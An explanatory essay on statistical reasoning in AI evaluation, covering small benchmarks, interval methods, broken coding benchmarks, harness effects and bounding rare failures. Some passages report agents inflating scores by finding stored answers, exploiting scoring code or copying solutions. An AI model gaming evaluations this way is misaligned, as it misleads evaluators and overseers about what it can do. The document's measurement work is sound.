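# Evaluating AI systems under deep uncertainty: reasoning from small samples and provisional models

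## What an AI evaluator has to infer, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results and draws a conclusion. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run evaluations, and major decisions now depend on the results. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a safety threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied such safeguards as a precaution in 2025, because their tests had set off early warnings or they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model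 to be over a threshold.

Evaluators usually have few observations, and the people who rely on their evaluations want to know about events that nobody has observed. Statistics has good tools for part of this problem, but the tools for the rest are weaker, and people disagree about which to use.

### From a test score to a judgement about risk

Suppose an evaluator gives a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, 100 tasks that each involve finding and exploiting a security flaw in a program. The agent succeeds on 70. A government wants to know how much harm the agent could do. To answer from these results alone, the evaluator has to infer how well the agent would do on similar tasks, then how it would behave when real users use it, then how likely and how large the damage would be.

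Every step needs assumptions from outside the score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and a set of assumptions A together support an inference I. They give three conditions that would together be sufficient for inferring performance on similar tasks from a score, though weaker ones may be enough: the test material is independent of the system, so the agent has not trained on the answers; the tasks are drawn independently from a single population; and there are enough of them.

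Benchmark designers often do not sample tasks at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict performance on larger numbers.

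Careful sampling does not remove the problem. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main measure of progress in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers recreated it using the original method and found that well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although the ranking of the models held. A stable ranking helps anyone who wants to know which model is better, but a safety threshold concerns an absolute level of ability, and the absolute scores did not carry over to the new pictures.

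The score may also misstate the agent's ability on the tested tasks themselves. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists ways in which agents inflate their scores by getting the right output without doing the task, such as finding the stored answers or exploiting the scoring code. Scores can also be too low, because evaluators may allow a system fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Under a definition in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so failing without trying does not show that it lacks the capability. These are all problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take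 it to measure.

AI systems can perform far worse in use than their abilities suggest. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The researchers point to the way people and models interacted, which testing the models alone could not have revealed. Newer models may do better with the public, but higher exam scores would not be evidence of that.

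Adding more studies may not close such gaps, as Reynolds (2026) shows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. One study may establish that a model answers legal questions from supplied texts. Another may establish that a law firm produces sound memos when its lawyers review the output of a search tool built on the model. Both findings can be right even if the first contributes nothing to the second. Two studies can be joined into a chain only if their objects, populations, conditions, outcomes and periods match, or if there is evidence for the link between them. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

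Risk, as safety engineers use the word, combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability assessment measures what a model can do, not how severe or likely a harm is. For the coding agent, someone still has to estimate how many attackers would use it, which targets they would choose, how defenders would respond and how much harm a successful attack would do. The 100 tasks measure none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI safety frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk.

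### Sampling, model and deep uncertainty

Sampling uncertainty remains because the evaluator has observed only some of the possible tasks, runs or people. Another 100 tasks from the same population might yield 64 successes, or 75. This uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so an evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve it.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations and assumptions used to interpret the data are right. ("Model" here means a statistical description of the data, not an AI system.) *Position* (2025) identifies a mismatch between how AI systems behave under test and the assumptions evaluators inherited from tests for people. Examiners generally assume that a person who can solve a problem can still solve it after a slight rewording, but AI systems are often sensitive to small changes, even ones not designed to trip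 them up. If the coding agent solves 70% of its tasks as written but would solve only 55% of reworded versions, an evaluator who assumes that wording makes no difference will report 70% for both. Testing the agent on ten thousand more tasks in the original style would make the evaluator more confident without reducing this error.

Deep uncertainty is a harder condition. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the conceptual models of the forces that shape the future, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. They recommend looking for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures.

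The total damage that advanced AI might do over the coming decades is an example of deep uncertainty. Specialists disagree about the mechanisms, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can list all the relevant events, a difficulty missing from the RAND definition. The paper contrasts this with drug safety, where a regulator who worries that a new medicine harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a given dose causes it. With an AI-assisted biological weapon, analysts would first have to work out what the weapon might be and how someone might deploy it. For AI, deep uncertainty therefore has to include disagreement about the list of possible outcomes as well as about models and probabilities.

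In economics, Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. In Knight's terms, the failure rate of a coding agent over thousands of runs is a risk, while the consequences of the first system able to do most of a scientist's work are an uncertainty. Safety engineers use "risk" more broadly, to cover both.

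Knight immediately qualified the distinction between risk and uncertainty. If someone can calculate a probability, he wrote, it does not matter how unique the case is. He added that a person facing a single decision acts the same way in both cases, turning their opinion into a proportion of successes in some number of trials and treating it like any other probability. Whether such a number counts as a probability depends on how one interprets probability.

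### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

A probability can be read as a frequency or as a degree of belief. Read as a frequency, "the agent solves this task with probability 0.7" means that about 70% of a long series of runs would succeed, which an evaluator can check by running the agent again. "There is a 10% probability that this agent could break into a hospital network unaided" expresses a degree of belief. The agent either has this ability or doesn't, and the 10% describes what the speaker knows.

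Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain why risk analysts need both frequencies and degrees of belief. Frequencies describe variation, such as the scatter between runs, which remains even when the success rate is known exactly. They cannot express a lack of knowledge, which new evidence can reduce. Analysts express this with degrees of belief, which they interpret by comparing them with familiar chances. For example, a belief of 25% matches the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. An assessor who finds one number too precise can state a range, such as 25% to 50%, which is the simplest form of imprecise probability.

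A drawback of degrees of belief is that two competent people can look at the same results and hold different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. The theory does, however, constrain how each of them should respond to new evidence.

### Bayes' rule

The constraint is Bayes' rule. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

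where P(H | E) reads "the probability of H given E". P(H) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after it.

Suppose an evaluator gives a prior of 10% to the hypothesis that an agent can carry out a certain kind of attack unaided. An agent with the ability would pass the evaluator's test 80% of the time. An agent without it would pass 5% of the time, through a leaked answer or a fault in the scoring. The agent passes. The posterior is

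0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.080 / 0.125 = 0.64.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary agents. Of the 100 that have the ability, 80 pass the test. Of the other 900, 45 pass. So 80 of the 125 that pass, or 64%, have the ability. If the agent had failed the test, the posterior probability that it has the ability would have been about 2.3%.

The prior matters a good deal. An evaluator who started at 1% would end at 14% after the same pass, and one who started at 50% would end at 94%. More evidence brings their estimates closer, if it really is new. A second pass on an independent test would raise the 64% to about 97%. But if a leaked answer explains the first pass, the agent will pass the same test again whether or not it has the ability, so repeating the test adds almost no evidence. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal this dependence between the results.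 The evaluator has to include it in the probabilities and may get it wrong, which is model uncertainty again.

### Confidence intervals, credible intervals and coverage

An evaluator who reports "70%" for the coding agent should also report a range. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100),

or about 61% to 79%. The 95% belongs to the procedure. If evaluators drew many fresh sets of 100 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. On this reading the true rate is a fixed number and this particular interval either contains it or misses it, so "there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 61% and 79%" is a misreading, though a very common one.

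A 95% credible interval does mean that the true success rate has a 95% probability of lying within it, given the model and the prior. Calculating one with Bayes' rule requires a prior. An evaluator who begins by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about 60% to 78%, which is almost the same as the confidence interval but has a different meaning. A more sceptical colleague might use a prior centred on 50%, with about the weight of 20 earlier tasks, and would get 58% to 75%. This disagreement is small with 100 tasks but would be much larger with ten.

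Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true value. Actual coverage can differ widely from stated coverage when an assumption fails. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and the agent solves either all five in a group or none. The evaluator then has 20 independent observations but believes there are 100. If the true success rate is 70%, the formula above still has a stated coverage of 95%, but only about 53% of its intervals contain the true rate.

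### Calibration and the scoring of forecasts

Calibration is the counterpart of coverage for forecasts of events. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should happen. A forecaster who knows that 30% of questions of a certain type resolve "yes" can be perfectly calibrated by answering 30% every time, but these forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Scoring rules reward forecasters for making that distinction as well as for being calibrated.

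The Brier score and the logarithmic score measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, such as a forecast of whether any AI system will pass a certain benchmark by the end of the year. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let o equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − o)². The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better for both scores as defined here.

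| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

The bolder forecaster wins on both rules if a system passes, and the cautious one does if none passes. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, so judging either one requires many resolved questions.

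Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they claim it is certain.

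The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat rare events differently. If an event happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would receive an infinite penalty. Forecasters often disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, so the choice of rule determines how much that disagreement affects their scores.

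### Why "provisional" applies twice

Developers replace their leading AI systems within months, often before researchers have published a careful study of the old ones. The medical study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced. Results for an old system apply to its successor only to the extent that the two are exchangeable, meaning that knowing which system is which would not change what we expect of either. They are rarely fully exchangeable, because developers build the successor to be better. Tests also stop distinguishing between systems once every new system gets a nearly perfect score. On ImageNet, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

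The statistical interpretation of a result is also provisional, and can change even if the AI system doesn't. ImageNet allows one correct label per picture, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its pictures have several plausible labels. When researchers scored models against expert labels that allowed more than one answer, the relative gains between models shrank, which changed the interpretation of earlier progress on the benchmark.

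If a new system and a new statistical method are introduced together, a jump in the reported figure could come from either. An analyst can separate them by applying the new method to the old results, but only if someone kept those results in enough detail. Reynolds makes the related point that averages can hide differences needed for later inference. A score of 70% may come from an agent that solves every easy task and no hard ones, or from one that solves 70% of each. A later analyst needs the task-by-task record, not just the average, to tell the two agents apart and reanalyze the data under a better model.

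## A benchmark score from twenty questions

Good test questions for advanced AI systems are expensive to write, so many benchmarks are small. The AIME II, a mathematics competition that evaluators also use as a benchmark, had 15 problems in 2025. A benchmark from the software company LangChain has 20 tasks, in which an agent must type strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova used the usual formula to compute 95% confidence intervals for several models on these 20 tasks. Some intervals extended past 100%, and others had zero width.

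### Intervals for 17 out of 20

Suppose a model answers 17 of 20 questions correctly. The evaluator wants to know its true accuracy, θ, the share of all the questions that could have been in the test that it would answer correctly. The observed accuracy, θ̂, is 0.85.

The usual formula, which gave the coding agent its interval of 61% to 79%, rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent observations varies around the true mean in a roughly normal, bell-shaped way. For N right-or-wrong answers, the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N). Here that is

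0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 0.85 ± 0.156,

or 69.4% to 100.6%. If the model gets all 20 right, the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though twenty questions had proved the model infallible.

Both faults arise because the formula uses the observed accuracy to estimate how much scores vary. The statistician E. B. Wilson published an alternative in 1927. His interval contains every θ that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ itself:

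|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/N).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[θ̂ + z²/2N ± z × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N).

For 17 correct answers out of 20, this gives an interval of 64.0% to 94.8%. Its centre is 79.4%, lower than the observed 85%, because the formula in effect adds about two right and two wrong answers to the data.

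A Bayesian evaluator instead starts from a prior, such as one that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the posterior after S correct answers out of N is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, which has a mean of (1 + S)/(2 + N). For 17 out of 20, this is Beta(18, 4), with a mean of 81.8%. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 63.7% to 94.6%.

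| Method | 17 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 69.4% to 100.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64.0% to 94.8% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 62.1% to 96.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 63.7% to 94.6% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, guarantees coverage of at least 95% at any sample size, but is usually wider than necessary as a result. The credible interval for a perfect score cuts equal amounts of probability from both ends, so it excludes 100%, even though 100% is the most probable single value. The narrowest interval with 95% of the probability runs from 86.7% to 100%.

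The posterior also gives the probability that the model's true accuracy is above a given threshold, which a confidence interval doesn't. If a developer had set the threshold at 80%, a score of 17 out of 20 would put that probability at 63%.

### How often the intervals are right

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended using the CLT formula to report a standard error beside every benchmark score, at a time when most developers reported no error bars. Miller treated the questions in a benchmark as draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions, and noted that the theorem needs a large number of them. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, but dispute its use on the small, specialised benchmarks that evaluators increasingly rely on.

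The paper measures coverage by simulation, because this requires knowing the true accuracy. The simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, it generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 simulated evaluations, and the exercise was repeated five times. At 100 questions, CLT intervals with a stated coverage of 95% contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed answers, also failed, partly because when all twenty observed answers are correct, every redrawn sample is all correct too, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

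About three-quarters of the gap between the CLT's average coverage of 92.5% and the intended 95% comes from evaluations in which the model gets every question right or every question wrong. The CLT gives these evaluations zero-width intervals, which always miss the true accuracy. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every total score from 0 to N is equally likely, so these cases make up 2 in 101 of the simulated 100-question evaluations. At 100 questions, the CLT's coverage is almost exactly 95% for a model with a true accuracy of 70%, but about 80% for a model with a true accuracy of 97%, compared with about 97% for Wilson's interval. The CLT is therefore least reliable for models that have nearly mastered a benchmark, as leading models often have.

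The simulation favored the Bayesian intervals. It drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran versions in which the models were mostly strong or mostly weak but the prior stayed uniform, and Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals. The case against the CLT doesn't depend on the Bayesian results, because Wilson's interval uses no prior.

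### How much the prior matters

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework *HiBayES*, in effect object that evaluators usually know how hard the test is and how similar models did on it, and that a uniform prior ignores this knowledge.

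At N = 20 the choice of prior makes a real difference. The table compares the uniform prior with two others: the sceptic's prior from the coding-agent example, centred on 50%, and the prior of an optimist who expects about 90%. The sceptic's and optimist's priors each carry as much weight as 20 earlier questions. The observed accuracy is 85% in both columns.

| Prior | After 17 of 20 | After 850 of 1,000 |
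|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 81.8% (64% to 95%) | 84.9% (83% to 87%) |
| Sceptic | 67.5% (52% to 81%) | 84.3% (82% to 86%) |
| Optimist | 87.5% (76% to 96%) | 85.1% (83% to 87%) |

The sceptic's and the optimist's estimates differ by 20 percentage points after 20 questions and by less than one point after 1,000. This is because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed accuracy. A prior worth 20 questions gets half the weight after 20 questions and 2% after 1,000. An evaluator who uses a non-uniform prior with a small benchmark should also show the result under at least one other prior, so that readers can tell how much of it came from the test.

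### Grouped questions, repeated answers and paired models

All these intervals assume 20 independent questions. Near-copied tasks broke that assumption for the coding agent, and reading tests break it by asking several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(CLT) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The variance increased ninefold, so the 9,622 questions provided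 about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected (clustered) CLT intervals, like the original ones, contained the true value less often than stated when data were scarce. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups reached the stated coverage, though here too the simulated data came from that same model.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. Running a model ten times on each of 20 questions gives 200 answers, but still only 20 questions. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers, and repetition reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, answering four times cuts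 it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, provided both answer the same questions. An evaluator can take the difference between their scores on each question and find the standard error of the average difference, which largely cancels out the difficulty of the questions. Miller illustrates this with two invented models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as separate samples, the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 1.0. If the models' scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 0.7.

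Twenty questions leave much more doubt. If one model gets 17 right and another gets 14, separate Beta posteriors give an 86% probability that the first is truly better. An evaluator who has the results for each question can refine this estimate with a paired Bayesian model, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend. With only the two totals, 86% is about the most anyone can say, which is well short of the usual standard for claiming a difference.

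### Partial pooling

Evaluators often have several small sets of questions from related fields. They could analyse each set alone, which wastes what the others reveal about the model, or merge them all, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, and Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES around it. Leaving out a rewriting that speeds up the computation, their basic model for one AI system tested in several domains is

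Correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ

domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

In the first line, the number of correct answers in domain j depends on the number of questions nⱼ and the system's true accuracy there, pⱼ. The second line converts that accuracy into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The third treats the domains' log-odds as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. μ and σ have their own priors, and the software estimates all the parameters together.

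This pulls a small domain's estimate towards the average. To a good approximation, the domain's own log-odds get a weight of Nθ̂(1 − θ̂), and the average gets a weight of 1/σ². Suppose the system's average accuracy over many domains is 70% and σ is 0.5. A domain with 17 of 20 correct is then estimated at 77% instead of 85%. With 850 of 1,000 correct, the estimate stays at 85%.

The estimate depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.1, 17 correct answers out of 20 would barely move the estimate from 70%. Luettgau and colleagues give σ a prior that makes values above 0.2 unlikely, and they describe their priors as mildly informative. This does little harm in their first worked case, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. In a domain with 20 questions, the same prior would keep the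 estimate close to the average almost regardless of the answers.

In the same case, the hierarchy keeps the number of questions in each domain from determining that domain's weight in the overall score. A plain average over all 8,025 answers would be about 78%, because reasoning has five times as many questions as the other domain. The hierarchical model puts overall performance about midway between the two. Whether the domains deserve equal weight is a judgement about what "overall" should mean.

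Luettgau and colleagues also claim that conventional error bars are misleadingly narrow compared with theirs. The comparison is unfair in this case because it sets conventional error bars of one standard error against a 95% Bayesian interval. The conventional 95% interval for coding would be 44.2% to 49.8%, practically the same as the Bayesian one.

### When the questions are faulty

A sampling interval describes how the score might change with other questions made in the same way. If that method introduces faults, the new questions will have them too.

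SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model must fix a fault in each one, and automatic tests check its work. OpenAI released it in 2024 after expert engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each. It became a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score reached 80.9%. The usual 95% interval around that score is 77.5% to 84.3%.

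OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4%, or about 82. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The audit selected problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362, but the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the whole set. If a model scored 80.9% without solving any of them, its accuracy on the remaining problems would be about 97%, far outside the interval.

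That calculation assumes the score is not inflated, but the audit also found errors that inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, which means those problems were in its training data. The score alone does not show whether leaked answers raise it more than faulty tests lower it.

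OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit that judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also included tasks with tests so weak that incomplete work could pass.

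If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests may explain part of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. With 731 tasks, the usual sampling error is about 3 points either way, less than half the gap between OpenAI's two estimates of how many tasks are broken.

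### When the score depends on the software around the model

A language model needs a harness to play a game or edit a program. The harness is the software that gives the model information, carries out its actions and determines what it retains from earlier steps. Changing the harness can change the score by more than any plausible sampling error.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, up to a maximum of 1. A system that needs 100 actions where a human needs 10 scores 1% on that level. Because the score is not a share of correct answers, the Wilson and Beta formulas do not apply to it.

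In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for one model on the same set of games. The first came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Because the games were the same, sampling of games cannot explain the gap. Luck within a run is also an unlikely explanation, because ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and never below 96.7% with the other.

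According to ARC Prize, the standard harness score shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the other score shows how well Astra does with the tools its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement.

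The problem with the 7.8% was under-elicitation, which means that a score is low because of poor prompting, tools or settings when the model could have done better. OpenAI's staff became suspicious because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games but struggled with simple puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the failures to the harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra also showed a gain from the same two features.

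A high score can also owe more to the harness than to the model. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the test using knowledge of it.

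Chollet's rule suits a contest between models, but an evaluator testing whether a system could do something dangerous has less reason to exclude a tailored harness, because a determined attacker would build one. A failure in such a test shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and settings the evaluator tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after a change to two settings that any paying developer could have made.

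## A dangerous behaviour that has not appeared in testing

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that handles customers' accounts, and the worst thing the agent could do is send private data to a stranger. Evaluators run it 1,000 times on realistic requests and it never does. The company expects ten million uses in the first year, ten thousand times the number of tests, and one leak could be a disaster. Its question is therefore harder to answer than the one raised by 17 correct answers out of 20, even though a perfect record over 1,000 runs looks much stronger.

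### What 1,000 clean runs rule out

Let p be the probability that the agent leaks data in any one run. Assume for now that p never changes and that the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the agent would have had only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 runs cleanly, so the evaluators can dismiss that value. If p were 0.1%, the chance would have been 37%, so they can't dismiss that one. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that gives a clean record a probability of exactly 5%:

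(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.299%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n whenever n is large, a shortcut known as the rule of three. (The Clopper–Pearson interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is nearer 3.7/n.)

A leak rate of 0.299% would mean about 29,900 leaks in ten million uses. The true number may well be zero, but the tests alone only slightly favour zero over several thousand. To lower the bound to one expected leak in ten million uses, the evaluators would need about 30 million runs without a leak.

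### The chance that a clean record continues

The company may prefer to ask how likely it is that the next m uses will all be clean. That requires a prior, and with the uniform prior the answer is a ratio of two averages over p:

A dangerous behaviour that has not appeared in n test runs may still appear in later ones. If runs are independent, each has the same probability p of showing the behaviour, and all values of p from 0 to 1 were considered equally likely before testing, then the probability that the next m runs will also be clean is ∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

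When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. So after 1,000 clean runs, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, and a 0.01% chance that the next ten million will be.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on p | Leaks in ten million uses at that bound | Chance of ten million clean uses, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29,900 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
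| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 | 9% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 | 50% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 75% |

One fair objection to the uniform prior is that it implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that the agent would leak data more than half the time, which nobody believed. A prior that favours low rates would give better odds, but the result would then depend heavily on that prior, which would need justification.

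### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, started from requirements such as the civil airliner limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

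They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and used a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), the continuous version of the formula above. An even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without one, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

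Stronger prior beliefs are of limited help when they have to supply nearly all of the confidence required. In one published example, software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Before the test, one prior that is just strong enough for an assessor to accept the software already gives it a 45.8% chance of surviving that long. The test raises that probability by only about four percentage points.

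Littlewood and Strigini then asked where such a strong belief could come from. A good development method is one possible source, but under a uniform prior, a method that has succeeded on ten projects out of ten has only an 11/12 chance of succeeding on the next, even assuming the projects are alike. A formal proof is another, but it covers a description of the product, which may differ from the product in use. Combining sources helps, but they judged the gain to be far smaller than the several orders of magnitude required.

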